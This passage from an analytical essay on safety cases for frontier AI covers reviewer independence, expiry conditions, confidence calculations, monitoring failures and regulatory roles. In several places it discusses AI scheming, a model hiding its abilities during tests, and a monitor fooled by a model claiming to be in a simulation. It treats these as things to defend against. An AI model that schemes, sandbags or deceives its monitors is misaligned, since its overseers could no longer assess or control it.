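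Practitioners value talking with an assurance case's authors. In interviews for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), one participant described a "big open discussion" between the authors and several reviewers as the best way to gain qualitative confidence. But reviewers who talk to the authors too early may adopt their assumptions. Given how little the findings of Greenwell's two reviewers overlapped, it seems wise for reviewers to work separately before the discussion. No experiment has tested this order, though, or compared outside reviewers with equally skilled people inside the company.

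For an important release, a developer could give two reviewers its test transcripts, the prompts that produced them and permission to interview staff. Each would submit a list of faults before seeing the other's. If each finds ten faults and nine are on both lists, they have probably found most of the faults that reviewers like them can find, but if only one is on both lists, many more probably remain.

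This is expensive, and the developer still controls access. It can redact evidence or reserve a right to block publication, as Anthropic has done with METR. Access alone doesn't guarantee a sound review either, as QinetiQ's part in the Nimrod safety case showed.

### A precise claim with expiry conditions

A reviewer can test a claim only if the claim makes clear which system, users, setting and harm it covers. DeepMind's reviewers had to settle several of these points for themselves before they could judge the evidence. Authors also can't rely on readers to notice vague wording. Greenwell's two reviewers identified ten instances of ambiguous or misleading language in the two air-traffic cases, but only two of the ten had been marked by both reviewers.

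AI companies are often vague about how much risk they will accept. All 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining this. Their thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition.

For M, a usable claim might be "Until 1 March, version 2 of M, used through our servers and with no connection to industrial software, does not enable people without security training to break into the control systems of a waterworks." The developer would also list events that would end the claim early, such as any further training, a new tool that connects M to other software, or a repeat test in which untrained people solve more than 6 of the 20 practice tasks.

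An author could narrow the claim until it is easy to prove, as the words "by technical means" would do for M. Managers can also extend expiry dates as a formality, without looking at the evidence again. No study has tested whether expiry conditions make anyone re-examine a case, but they take almost no effort to write.

### Monitoring and incident feedback

Flaws that reviewers miss before release may show up in use. Greenwell and colleagues propose treating a systemic failure as evidence of a flaw in the safety case. Investigators would find and repair the flawed step, then add the error to a list that later authors can check. The idea came partly from their study of a system that warns air traffic controllers when an aircraft is too low. The system's failure contributed to a major airline accident.

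Anthropic's response to its incidents in 2026 is the best documented example of feedback from incidents in frontier AI. The company raised a risk rating and discovered a blind spot in its monitors. This feedback clearly improved what Anthropic knew, but it is harder to establish whether it made later models safer.

Monitoring fails when nobody searches properly for problems and people treat the lack of reports as evidence of safety. It also comes too late for irreversible harms, so it cannot replace work done before release.

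For M, the developer could log requests that involve industrial control systems and have people examine a random sample, including requests the automatic filter had passed. An incident that matched a defeater marked as "answered" would suspend the safety case until someone had reviewed it.

### Starting early and keeping the case current

A safety case written after a system is finished usually comes too late to change a dangerous design. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) warns that teams who see the task as producing a document are likely to write it after the fact, when confirmation bias is hard to avoid. The paper also argues that safety cases can improve substantially without additional notations or tools, a useful caution for developers considering buying software to draw them.

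Some choices are available only before training. Feakins and colleagues give the example of an architecture that performs better but obscures the model's reasoning. Managers who adopt it may lose the ability to monitor the chain of thought, and a safety case written at release cannot restore that ability. Developers can also filter information about weapons out of the training data. Removing that information is much harder once the model has learned it.

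Maintenance is meant to deal with evidence that later proves unreliable. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna describe a safety case that is already in force when an investigation finds that one of the engineers who verified the system was not properly trained. That engineer's other checks are now in doubt, and so is other work approved by the same assessor. The damage to the top-level claim could be trivial or fatal. Hobbs and colleagues propose working out in advance which pieces of evidence would undermine the whole case if they were wrong. An AI developer could check in the same way whether its case depends on a set of practice tasks whose answers might have leaked into the training data.

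The evidence for starting early is expert opinion, supported by the example of the Nimrod. Nobody has compared early safety cases with late ones on similar systems. If engineers stop updating an early draft, it may describe a model that no longer exists. A sensible compromise for a frontier model is to write a short draft before training and revise it at fixed points, such as before internal use and before release.

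### Evidence about the organisation

A test result is only as reliable as the people and procedures that produced it. For example, the unanimous result of Anthropic's staff survey about Opus 4.6 is much less reassuring once readers know that some respondents changed their answers after the company followed up.

Many companies have yet to adopt basic controls, at least on paper. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 companies a zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. The median overall governance score was 20%, but a company that copied its peers' best practice on every point would have scored 75%.

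The danger is that evidence of good procedures replaces evidence about the model. Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez point out in *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations* that an argument from compliance with a standard cannot ensure that the evidence is sufficient. The building owners in the previous examples made this mistake by concentrating on process.

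In a frontier safety case, this evidence should therefore support claims about how trustworthy the tests are. The developer could state who ran them, whether those people's bonuses depended on the release date, who could have stopped the release, and when someone last stopped one. Readers should know if nobody has ever used that veto, though this may only mean that nothing has gone wrong.

### Reusable templates

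A safety case template lists the claims that every case of a certain kind must support, and the author fills in the details. It should save time and make it harder to leave something out.

In *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues tried out their own templates on an avionics system and on the Wildcat, a prototype driverless vehicle made by BAE Systems. One of the Wildcat's safety requirements was to keep to its last good path if it lost its satellite signal. The template called for an explanation of how the software could contribute to a hazard, which the requirement did not include. The team had to restate the problem in a form they could argue about and test: the vehicle might hit an object because its software failed to plan a safe path without the signal.

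That is a real benefit, but the people who reported it had designed the templates, and on the Wildcat they followed only one part of one hazard. They also found that newcomers struggled and needed better instructions.

The cyber template described at the start is the obvious candidate for frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues object that it offers evidence for one of its claims, that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without an argument connecting the evidence to the claim. A gap like that in a popular template could spread to every company that uses it, while in a single safety case it may affect only one model. OpenAI will probably need templates if every research job really has to have an approved safety case, so it should have outsiders look for flaws in the template before anyone fills it in.

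### Diagrams and formal notation

Diagrams are meant to make the path from evidence to claim easy to follow. Most experiments on them come from neighbouring fields, such as computer security, and none of those described here tested whether reviewers catch more unsafe systems when they have a diagram.

In *Model Comprehension for Security Risk Assessment*, Labunets, Massacci and colleagues ran two studies in which 69 and 83 participants answered questions about the risks in healthcare and online banking systems. Tables worked better than diagrams for simple questions and, in some cases, for complex ones. Other results are more favorable to graphics. In *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models*, Volden-Freberg and Erdogan (2019) found that people understood graphical and textual notes on a threat diagram equally well but needed 23% less time per task with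 the graphical ones. Staron, Burden and Heldal report a study in which 87 students understood software requirements better when the documents included diagrams.

These findings are compatible because the students in the last study had diagrams in addition to text, whereas Labunets and colleagues compared diagrams with tables containing the same information. Diagrams may therefore be useful alongside text but a poor replacement for tables.

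The most relevant experiments are about finding hazards. Labunets and colleagues summarise several by Stålhane and Sindre, in which written descriptions of misuse helped people find more threats involving users and functions, and sequence diagrams helped them find more threats inside the system. A team looking for hazards should probably use both. In two earlier studies by Labunets and colleagues, participants thought visual methods were more effective, but the results were similar, so a team should not choose a method by its popularity.

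BlackBerry QNX, a software company, claims in a white paper that there is some evidence that Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) encourages confirmation bias, because the analyst sets out to find an argument that the system is safe. The same complaint applies to a safety case written in ordinary prose, so changing the notation is unlikely to remove the bias.

Formal logic lets a computer check the argument. Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, examined 20 papers that proposed this and found no substantial evidence of a benefit in any. He also looked at the kinds of faults that Greenwell's reviewers had found. None was strictly formal, so a proof checker would probably have missed them. He gives the example of an invented company called the Desert Bank. From the premises that banks are next to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank, a computer will prove that the Desert Bank is next to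 a river.

A frontier developer could put its claims and evidence in a table, with one small diagram of the top levels of the argument. It has no good reason to make reviewers learn a notation first.

### Numerical confidence scores

A confidence score combines doubts about separate pieces of evidence into a probability that the top-level claim is true. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) present one of the newest methods in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* and call it simple, systematic and sound. It may be an improvement, but some earlier methods gave implausible results.

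A score also gives authors a target. If a model may be released at 95% confidence, a team at 93% will be tempted to adjust its inputs to raise the score. Until someone has compared such scores with what later happened to real systems, frontier developers should use them only internally, to find out which doubts matter most.

### Does the precedent of other industries carry over?

Papers that recommend AI safety cases often mention their long use in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues (March 2026) argue that this precedent is a reason to write AI safety cases only if developers also adopt those industries' techniques.

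Their main complaint is that research on AI safety cases concentrates on whether a finished model is safe to deploy. The developer tests the model and, finding no serious problem, argues that it is safe. In aerospace, they write, a system is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Some of the AI papers mention earlier stages of development, but in little detail.

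Feakins and colleagues also find the treatment of hazards inconsistent. Clymer and colleagues analyse only catastrophes, meaning events that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal counts as a hazard only once it can do that much damage, and who decides. They criticise a 2025 paper from the UK AI Security Institute for implying that arguments about company culture matter only for less capable systems. They think such arguments may matter more as models become more capable, because a more opaque and dangerous model needs a more careful organisation.

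The paper sketches an alternative safety case covering two dangers: a model that only appears to share its developers' goals, and a model that helps someone make weapons of mass destruction. Evidence for each comes from development, deployment and the period after release. The sketch is clear but only an illustration, and the paper does not test whether a case built this way leads to better decisions.

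A defender of the AI papers could reply that many of the inherited methods assume well-understood components and slow change. Engineers know roughly how and how often a valve fails, so they can calculate the risk from a system of valves. Nobody can divide a large language model into parts that are understood this well. Feakins and colleagues concede much of this. They expect many quantitative methods, as well as formal methods, to work poorly for frontier AI, and they acknowledge that the field lacks the established standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements.

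Stelling and colleagues add that older industries learned gradually from accidents. AI developers may not be able to, because some harms could be irreversible and capabilities can improve before adequate safeguards exist. Unlike a mechanical part such as a valve, a model might also hide its abilities during a test.

The reply is right about failure rates and formal proofs, and it also weakens the comparison with aircraft. An aerospace engineer can often predict how a design change will affect safety. An AI developer who filters dangerous material out of the training data has to test the finished model to find out how much ability remains. Evidence from development will therefore usually carry less weight for AI than for aircraft, and AI safety cases will have to rely more on tests.

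But the reply does not justify leaving out hazard analysis, early decisions or evidence about the organisation, none of which requires well-understood components. The clinical teams found hazards in hospital pathways that nobody fully understood. Fast change is a reason to set shorter expiry dates and keep the case current. Feakins and colleagues are right about these omissions, though OpenAI has since begun to address one of them by proposing safety cases for training runs in its September guidelines.

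They are less convincing when they object to reviewing "risk cases" alongside safety cases. They argue that industry authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. These are weak reasons not to use a risk case as a supplement. The counter-cases against DeepMind's argument were supplements of this kind, and they produced some of the most useful objections in the review.

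Even a developer that adopted every missing practice would be following a precedent with weak evidence behind it. Ibrahim Habli, who co-wrote the critique, had already concluded in 2021 that the evidence was weak. Each practice therefore has to be justified separately.

### A minimum set for a developer with little time

A developer with a few weeks before a release could do the following and leave the rest:

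1. Write the top-level claim in a sentence or two, including the model version, the users, the setting and the events that end the claim.
2. List the hazards before choosing the tests, with help from someone who knows the systems or people at risk.
3. Ask two people who gain nothing from the release to look for defeaters separately and then compare their lists.
4. Let at least one outsider read raw transcripts and question staff about the claim that matters most.
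5. Name a person who must reopen the case after an incident and can suspend use of the model in the meantime.

The hazard list, the search for defeaters and the outside reviewer have each revealed something useful in at least one documented case. The advice on wording the claim has weaker support, mainly from the trouble that unclear claims have caused reviewers. The expiry conditions, the power to suspend use and the advice to use two people instead of one or five are based on judgement alone.

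A developer with more time should start the next model's safety case before training begins, because some of the safest options will be gone by release day. This recommendation is also only a judgement.

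## How far a safety case should raise confidence

Anyone who receives a safety case already has some opinion of the system, and three short calculations can help to judge how much the case should change it. Their inputs are made up, except where the text names a source, and the results are not scores for any real system. They are useful because they show which unknown matters most, and so what to ask the developer.

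### What a pass is worth

A safety case review, like a medical test, is sometimes wrong. Suppose that, before review, a system has a 0.80 chance of being acceptable, and that an acceptable system has a 0.90 chance of passing. Of 1,000 such systems, 800 would be acceptable, and 720 of those would pass. How much a pass should raise confidence then depends on the false-pass rate, which is the share of the 200 unacceptable systems that also pass.

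| False-pass rate (invented) | Acceptable systems that pass | Unacceptable systems that pass | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 720 | 180 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 720 | 100 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 720 | 20 | 0.97 |

If reviewers pass 90% of unacceptable systems, they pass them as often as acceptable ones, so a pass should not raise confidence. If they pass 50%, about one in eight of the systems that pass is unacceptable. If they pass 10%, one in 37 is.

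Nobody has measured the false-pass rate for AI safety cases, so readers don't know which row of the table applies to them. A pilot study could measure it. A high refusal rate would not show that the false-pass rate is low, because a strict reviewer can reject many safe systems and still pass the dangerous ones.

If the starting figure were 0.50 instead of 0.80, a pass would raise confidence to 0.64 with a false-pass rate of 0.5, or to 0.90 with a rate of 0.1. Developers will often justify a high starting figure with their own test results. If those results are also the main evidence in the safety case, a reader who starts at 0.80 and then raises that figure because of the pass counts them twice.

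A second review can help only if the reviewer tests the safety case separately. If each reviewer has a false-pass rate of 0.5 and they err independently, two passes would raise confidence from 0.80 to about 0.93. If the second reviewer trusts the first, confidence stays at 0.88, no matter how many people sign the document. The independent adviser's support for the Nimrod safety case was worth very little for much the same reason.

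### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

A confidence of 0.88 that a system is acceptable leaves open how dangerous it is if it isn't. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a way to include this. They point out that when experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, the result holds only if their argument is sound. The full risk has two parts:

total risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is unsound × risk if it is unsound)

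Suppose a safety case puts the yearly chance of some serious harm at 1 in 100,000. A reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the chance of harm would be 1 in 1,000. The total is then

0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.0000595

or about 6 in 100,000, which is six times the stated figure. More than four-fifths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the developer did more work and lowered its own estimate to 1 in a million, the total would still be about 5 in 100,000. Halving the chance of an unsound argument would bring it down to about 3.5 in 100,000. With these numbers, the developer should spend its next month looking for flaws in the argument, not refining the estimate.

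The effect grows as the stated risk shrinks. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report gives the probability of a catastrophe as one in a billion. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the report is flawed, the total probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

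It is hard to say how often careful arguments are unsound, but Ord and colleagues collected error rates from other fields. One estimate is that journals would retract 0.1–1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. Hospitals get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. These figures are not about safety cases, where the record so far is worse. None of the 13 hospital safety cases had a strong argument for a clear claim, and METR found Anthropic's argument about automated research inadequate. Assuming only a 5% chance that the argument in a developer's first safety case is unsound is therefore probably generous.

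An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, began operating, physicists considered whether it could create a kind of matter that would destroy the Earth. They judged it safe in a report, partly because cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions and the Earth and Moon have survived. Five years after the accelerator started running, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a gap in this reasoning. Nobody could observe that their planet had been destroyed, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. After correcting for this, they still estimated that the risk was very low, at less than one in a trillion per year.

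The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the argument is unsound, and Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea of this risk for particle accelerators. For a model like M, the invented model in the water-works example, the reader can at least ask what else might prevent harm. The works may have staff who would notice an intruder, or valves that only someone on site can open.

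An unsound argument might overstate the risk instead of understating it, but a stated risk of one in a billion leaves far more room for error above it than below. Nor does this reasoning condemn every safety case, even though no argument is certain to be sound. Ord and colleagues reply that a second argument helps if it can survive the failure of the first. For example, physicists gave three reasons not to worry about black holes at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Any black hole should decay at once. If one did not decay, it should be unable to lose its electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced equally dangerous ones. If a stable one did lose its charge, either it would take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume the Earth, or others like it would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

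Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, model and calculations to look for flaws in each. In M's safety case, a calculation error would be miscounting the practice tasks that people solved. A model error would be choosing tasks that are unlike real break-ins. A theory error would be believing that intruders need technical skill, when a stolen password would do. Reviewers who only recheck the test scores will find only the calculation errors. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. The explosion was 15 megatons, when they had predicted 4–8.

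### The worst case that doubt leaves open

Sometimes a reader cannot estimate how dangerous the system would be if the argument failed. British nuclear assessors faced a version of this problem in the early 1990s when licensing the Sizewell B reactor. The software in its main protection system was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 times the reactor needed it, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 failure in 1,000 would be acceptable, partly because assessors could make a stronger claim for the simpler backup system. The regulators accepted this weaker requirement.

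According to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), some people seem to have reasoned that they were fairly confident of a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, so 1 in 1,000 was cautious enough to treat as certain. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* works out when this reasoning is justified.

Let y be the claimed limit on the probability of failure, and x the reader's doubt that the claim is true. With probability 1 − x the claim is true, and the failure probability is then at most y. With probability x the claim is false. The reader knows nothing about how false, so the worst possibility is that the system fails every time, which is a probability of 1. Together these give

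(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

If the doubt is 0.01 and the claimed limit is 0.0001, the worst case is 0.010099, or about 1 in 100. This is about a hundred times the claimed limit, and almost all of it comes from the doubt. With the same 1% doubt, even a claim that the system never fails would leave a worst case of 1 in 100. To treat a limit of 1 in 1,000 as certain, the Sizewell assessors would have needed 99.91% confidence in a limit of 1 in 10,000.

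Bishop and colleagues say that this bound is too conservative to be of practical use by itself, since few people believe that a system that misses its target will fail every time. But *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) argues that an extreme answer shows which unfavourable claims the evidence is too weak to rule out. A reader who finds 1 in 100 absurd must have some reason to think the system cannot be that bad, and should ask for that reason to appear in the safety case.

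Such a reason is a fallback claim, and it can lower the bound a great deal. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives an example in which assessors are 99% confident that the chance of an accident is at most 1 in a billion, and certain that it is at most 1 in 1,000. The bound is then about 1 in 100,000, which is still 10,000 times the 1 in a billion of the main claim. Ord and colleagues use the same calculation, but with a best guess in place of the upper limit. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) observes that regulators like to see fallback claims, which would be superfluous if the main claim were certain. He thinks the regulators are right.

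A record of safe operation also lowers the bound. The figures below, from Bishop and colleagues' 2011 paper, are for an expert who is 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in 2,000 uses.

| Uses so far without a failure | Worst-case probability of failure at the next use |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 |
| 10 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.00057 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 |

The bound falls quickly because a system that always fails would have failed on its first use, so a few successes rule out the highest failure rates. It never falls below the original claim of 0.0005 unless the expert also sees some chance that the system has no faults. The bound falls more slowly when the expert starts with more doubt and the claim is stricter. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini calculate that someone who is 80% confident that the risk is at most 1 in 100,000 needs about 1,000 accident-free uses before treating it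 as 1 in 10,000.

These results assume that past uses resemble future ones and that someone notices every failure. Neither assumption is safe for frontier AI. Customers keep finding new uses for a model, the model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and Anthropic's January 2026 incident went unnoticed for about seven months. If a single failure would be catastrophic, the developer also can't run the first 50 uses as an experiment.

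Testing before release avoids that danger but takes a great many trials. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10 takes 29 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995. By the same formula, one in ten million would take about 30 million trials. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case uses one in ten million as its yearly threshold, and testing could not directly show that a system meets it even if each trial could stand for a whole year of use.

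### When sub-claim probabilities may not be multiplied

A safety case usually has many sub-claims. Multiplying the confidence in each gives the correct confidence in the whole if the sub-claims are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true would not change your confidence in the others. It also works if you estimate your confidence in each sub-claim after the first assuming that the earlier ones are true. Otherwise the product may be wrong, and how much this matters depends on the form of the argument.

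Suppose M's developer is 90% confident that the model gives untrained people little help in finding unknown weaknesses, and 90% confident that it gives them little help in exploiting published ones. Multiplying gives 81% confidence that both sub-claims are true. But both rely on the practice tasks being realistic, so they may be false together if the tasks are too artificial. Because of this overlap, confidence that both are true could be as high as 90%. If the two were never false together, it would be 80%. The product is therefore off by at most nine percentage points. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves that multiplication understates reliability, and so errs on the safe side, when two parts must both work and tend to work or fail together.

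Multiplying probabilities is dangerous when the argument relies on one safeguard to catch what another misses. Suppose one safeguard fails 10% of the time and a second fails 20% of the time. If they are independent, both fail 2% of the time. Without evidence of independence, *R-BED* gives a range of 0 to 10% for the chance that both fail. At the top of that range, the second safeguard fails every time the first does, so it adds no protection.

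This could easily happen with AI monitors. One of Anthropic's monitors missed an incident because it accepted a model's repeated claim to be in a simulation. A similar monitor would probably have made the same mistake. Before relying on a figure obtained by multiplying two safeguards' failure rates, a reviewer should ask what single cause could defeat both. The same question applies to two reviewers or two arguments that supposedly support each other.

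When every sub-claim must be true, a cautious reader can add the doubts instead of multiplying the confidences. If two sub-claims each carry 10% doubt, the total doubt is at most 20%, whether or not the sub-claims depend on each other. If the doubts add up to 100% or more, the method gives no assurance.

### A proposal for frontier AI

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried both methods on a small part of a cyberattack safety case based on Goemans and colleagues' template. They followed Assurance 2.0, which reviewers later applied to DeepMind's safety case. In this approach, the developer builds an argument in which every step is logically valid, searches for defeaters, and decides whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. The developer assigns probabilities only after judging the argument sound.

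The chosen part of the safety case covers the claim that the developer can detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. That requires monitoring to spot the attack within one day, staff to revise the safety case within five, and the company to switch off the model within one more. Each of these three claims has an assumption linking it to its evidence. A fourth assumption is that the three activities follow one another without delay, so the argument depends on three claims and four assumptions.

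Barrett and colleagues assigned illustrative confidences of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 to the three claims, and further figures to the assumptions. Multiplying the confidences gave an overall confidence of about 0.2, while adding up the doubts left zero confidence. To reach 95% by either method, they would have needed about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts. One part is that executives would switch off a commercial model within a day, and it is hard to see what evidence could make anyone that sure of it.

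A full safety case would have many more parts. With 100 independent parts, each given 99.3% confidence, overall confidence would be only about 50%. A developer that spells out its assumptions may therefore get a lower score than one that leaves them out. Bloomfield and Rushby, who devised the method, allow assessors to adjust the figures by hand to compensate, but Barrett and colleagues object that this is subjective. Bloomfield and Rushby also advise using the results to compare arguments or decide where to do more work, because the absolute values mean little. Barrett and colleagues list independence among the assumptions of the adding method, but its bound holds without independence.

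To obtain the probabilities, Barrett and colleagues propose a panel of language models. Fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that is now long out of date, played experts such as economists and policy analysts. Each gave an estimate, received a summary of the others' answers and could revise its own, for up to five rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often events happened. The researchers then asked the panel about eight defeaters from the cyber template. It rated seven of them 62% to 73% likely to hold and the eighth, that models scheme and bypass fine-tuning, 19% likely. Ten repeat runs gave similar answers.

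The panel's agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because its 50 members are copies of one model, with the same training and probably the same blind spots. Nobody has checked whether the panel was right about the eight defeaters, whereas the Metaculus questions had known answers. The panel's estimates may help a team decide what to investigate first, but they are not evidence that a safety case is sound.

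The proposal's treatment of defeaters is more useful. The team looks for defeaters first, followed by colleagues who did not work on the case and then by outsiders, with revisions after each round. The developer gives priority to doubts that are likely to be right, would most damage the argument and are easy to check. Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. Under this rule, readers can tell without a probability that M's safety case fails until someone answers the objection about the stolen password.

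Barrett and colleagues conclude that putting numbers on confidence is difficult, but that trying to do so can improve a safety case. They also cite interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom viewed numerical methods negatively and only one positively.

### Why a calculated confidence can mislead

The most thorough criticism of such numbers is an older paper, Graydon and Holloway's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), which examined 12 proposed methods. The papers proposing these methods mostly supported them with a worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced these examples where they could, changed the inputs, and got results that made no sense for nine of the 12 methods. The other three could not be tested this way because their papers gave no suitable example.

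In one of the nine, the argument is that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. This is convincing only if there are no other serious hazards. In the original example, the analyst is 85% confident that the list of hazards is complete, and the method gives 89% confidence that the system is safe. Graydon and Holloway raised the confidence in the list to 99.9%, and the result rose to 90%. When they lowered it to 0.1%, meaning that the analyst is almost certain the list is incomplete, the method still gave 86% confidence that the system is safe.

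Graydon and Holloway accept that these cases may be extreme and that the methods may work well in ordinary ones. Showing this would take studies of how accurately typical analysts assess typical arguments, and they knew of none that settled the matter. They also warn that consistent results don't show that a method is accurate, since one that always gives "medium confidence" is perfectly repeatable and measures nothing. This warning applies equally to the panel of language models. Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody can justify using one of these methods to decide which critical systems to deploy.

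Bloomfield and Rushby expect their method to escape this criticism because it is conservative and applies only to arguments that have passed a check for soundness. That is a fair answer to the example above, since an argument with an incomplete list of hazards should fail the check. But the method then relies on the people doing the checking, whose error rate is unknown. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), Rushby says his view of probabilistic methods is more optimistic than the one in the NASA report he had helped to write, but he also says there is no generally agreed way to assess arguments that fall short of proof.

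The three calculations at the start of this section also rely on guesses, but each has only two or three inputs, so a reader can change one and quickly see whether the conclusion still holds. The answers become misleading when someone copies them into a release document without the guesses behind them.

### Reaching a judgement on a particular case

A decision-maker can use all this without calculating an overall score. The place to start is the weakest step of the argument, meaning one that the top-level claim depends on heavily but that has little evidence. One way to find it is to suppose each step in turn is false and see what remains of the argument. In M's safety case, the weakest step is the claim that the developer has listed every way into the water works. The whole argument depends on this claim, and none of the 20 practice tasks tests it.

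The decision-maker should then ask who tried to break that step, what access they had and what they found. Approval from outside reviewers is not enough, because they may have spent their time on the test scores. If nobody outside the developer's team has challenged the list, the decision-maker should assume a high false-pass rate, and the pass should barely change their mind. The pass deserves more weight if a water engineer and an investigator of real break-ins spent a week looking for routes missing from the list and recorded what they tried.

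The more severe the possible harm, the less doubt a decision-maker can tolerate. Suppose the invented figures used earlier apply to M, so that the total yearly risk of a serious break-in is about 6 in 100,000, and that the decision-maker will accept no more than 2 in 100,000. To meet that limit, the developer could search for flaws until the chance of an unsound argument fell from 5% to about 1%. Or it could make harm less likely even if the argument is unsound, for example by blocking requests that involve industrial control systems. If this cut the risk under an unsound argument from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the total would be about 1.5 in 100,000. For a model that could at worst help someone deface a website, a 5% chance that the argument is unsound might be acceptable.

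Often nobody can defend even rough figures. The decision-maker can then ask what would happen if the weakest step were wrong, and whether anyone would notice in time to prevent irreversible harm. If the harm would be severe and nobody would notice in time, the safety case is not enough on its own, however carefully the developer has argued the other steps.

Finally, the decision-maker should write down what the case cannot support. For M, they might write that the case does not show that the model is safe against intruders with stolen passwords, and does not cover later versions or customers who connect it to industrial software. They should add that 20 practice tasks cannot be used to estimate the probability of serious harm. These limits belong next to the top-level claim, where anyone who later cites the safety case will see them.

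## What role to give safety cases in release decisions and regulation

A safety case is easier to judge if everyone knows beforehand what will depend on it. A company's board or a regulator has four main options, shown here for M, the invented model in the water-works example.

| Role of the safety case | What happens if M's safety case is weak | What has to be true for this to work |
|---|---|---|
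| Condition for release or further training | The developer has to stop | Good safety cases are possible, and reviewers can recognise bad ones |
| One input among several | Managers or officials weigh the weakness against other evidence | The people deciding are willing to change their minds |
| Published document for scrutiny | Outsiders criticise it, but M may go on sale anyway | Outsiders can see enough to find faults, and their criticism has consequences |
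| No special role | Nothing, because nobody has to write one | Someone knows which rules and tests will prevent the harm |

A regulator can combine these, for example by making a safety case a condition of release and also requiring the developer to publish it.

### A condition for release or further training

The main attraction of making a safety case a condition of release is that not knowing whether a model is safe counts against releasing it. Under most product rules, a regulator needs a reason to stop a release, whereas under this condition the developer needs a good reason to go ahead. That seems fair when the developer holds most of the information.

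The other attraction is flexibility. Buhl and colleagues argue that developers should be able to assess each system with the methods that suit it. A law that prescribed M's 20 practice tasks would become useless once a new model could solve them all, but a law requiring the developer to argue that its model doesn't enable amateurs to attack a waterworks would still make sense. The UK AI Security Institute supports safety cases for the same two reasons.

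Even these supporters have not called for an immediate legal barrier to release. Buhl and colleagues want developers to start writing and sharing safety cases now and commit to using them in future release decisions. They ask governments to encourage the practice, support research and help build up independent reviewers, but only to "consider" using safety cases to check compliance with future regulation. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of much more dangerous systems.

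Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that companies could meet such a condition when it mattered most. What he calls a high-assurance safety case would have to show, in a form outsiders could audit, that a company had less than about a 0.25% chance of ever causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. In early 2025, he estimated a less than 20% chance that companies could make such a case for the first AI to outperform top human experts at nearly all intellectual work, if it were built within four years.

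One obstacle is that the company would have to protect the model's weights from the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable states. Greenblatt thinks no company is likely to manage that in four years.

The other obstacle is scheming. Greenblatt could imagine putting the chance of scheming at about 3% if the model's design, its behaviour in tests and experiments on similar models all gave favourable results, which he thought unlikely. To reach 0.25%, the company would have to cut the risk by another factor of 12. It might argue that its safeguards would stop even a scheming model, but he saw perhaps a 40% chance that even a tenfold reduction by this route would be too burdensome to achieve. A company could therefore have a good chance of building a safe system without being able to show that it had done so.

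Earlier AI systems might speed up the safety research. Greenblatt's optimistic estimate assumes one year with AI that makes research three times as fast and another with AI that makes it ten times as fast, with half the benefit lost to delays. That would add about six years of work. But about five of those years would come from the faster AI, and the company would first need a safety case showing that this AI was not sabotaging the research.

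Greenblatt also predicts that companies would go ahead without an adequate safety case, because waiting for one could take many years, and by then the company would no longer be a leading developer. More controversially, he thinks a company that is more responsible than its rivals often shouldn't pause alone, because it could use its own models to reduce the danger from its rivals' models. If managers accept that reasoning, they will drop a safety case requirement they set for themselves when it would force them to pause.

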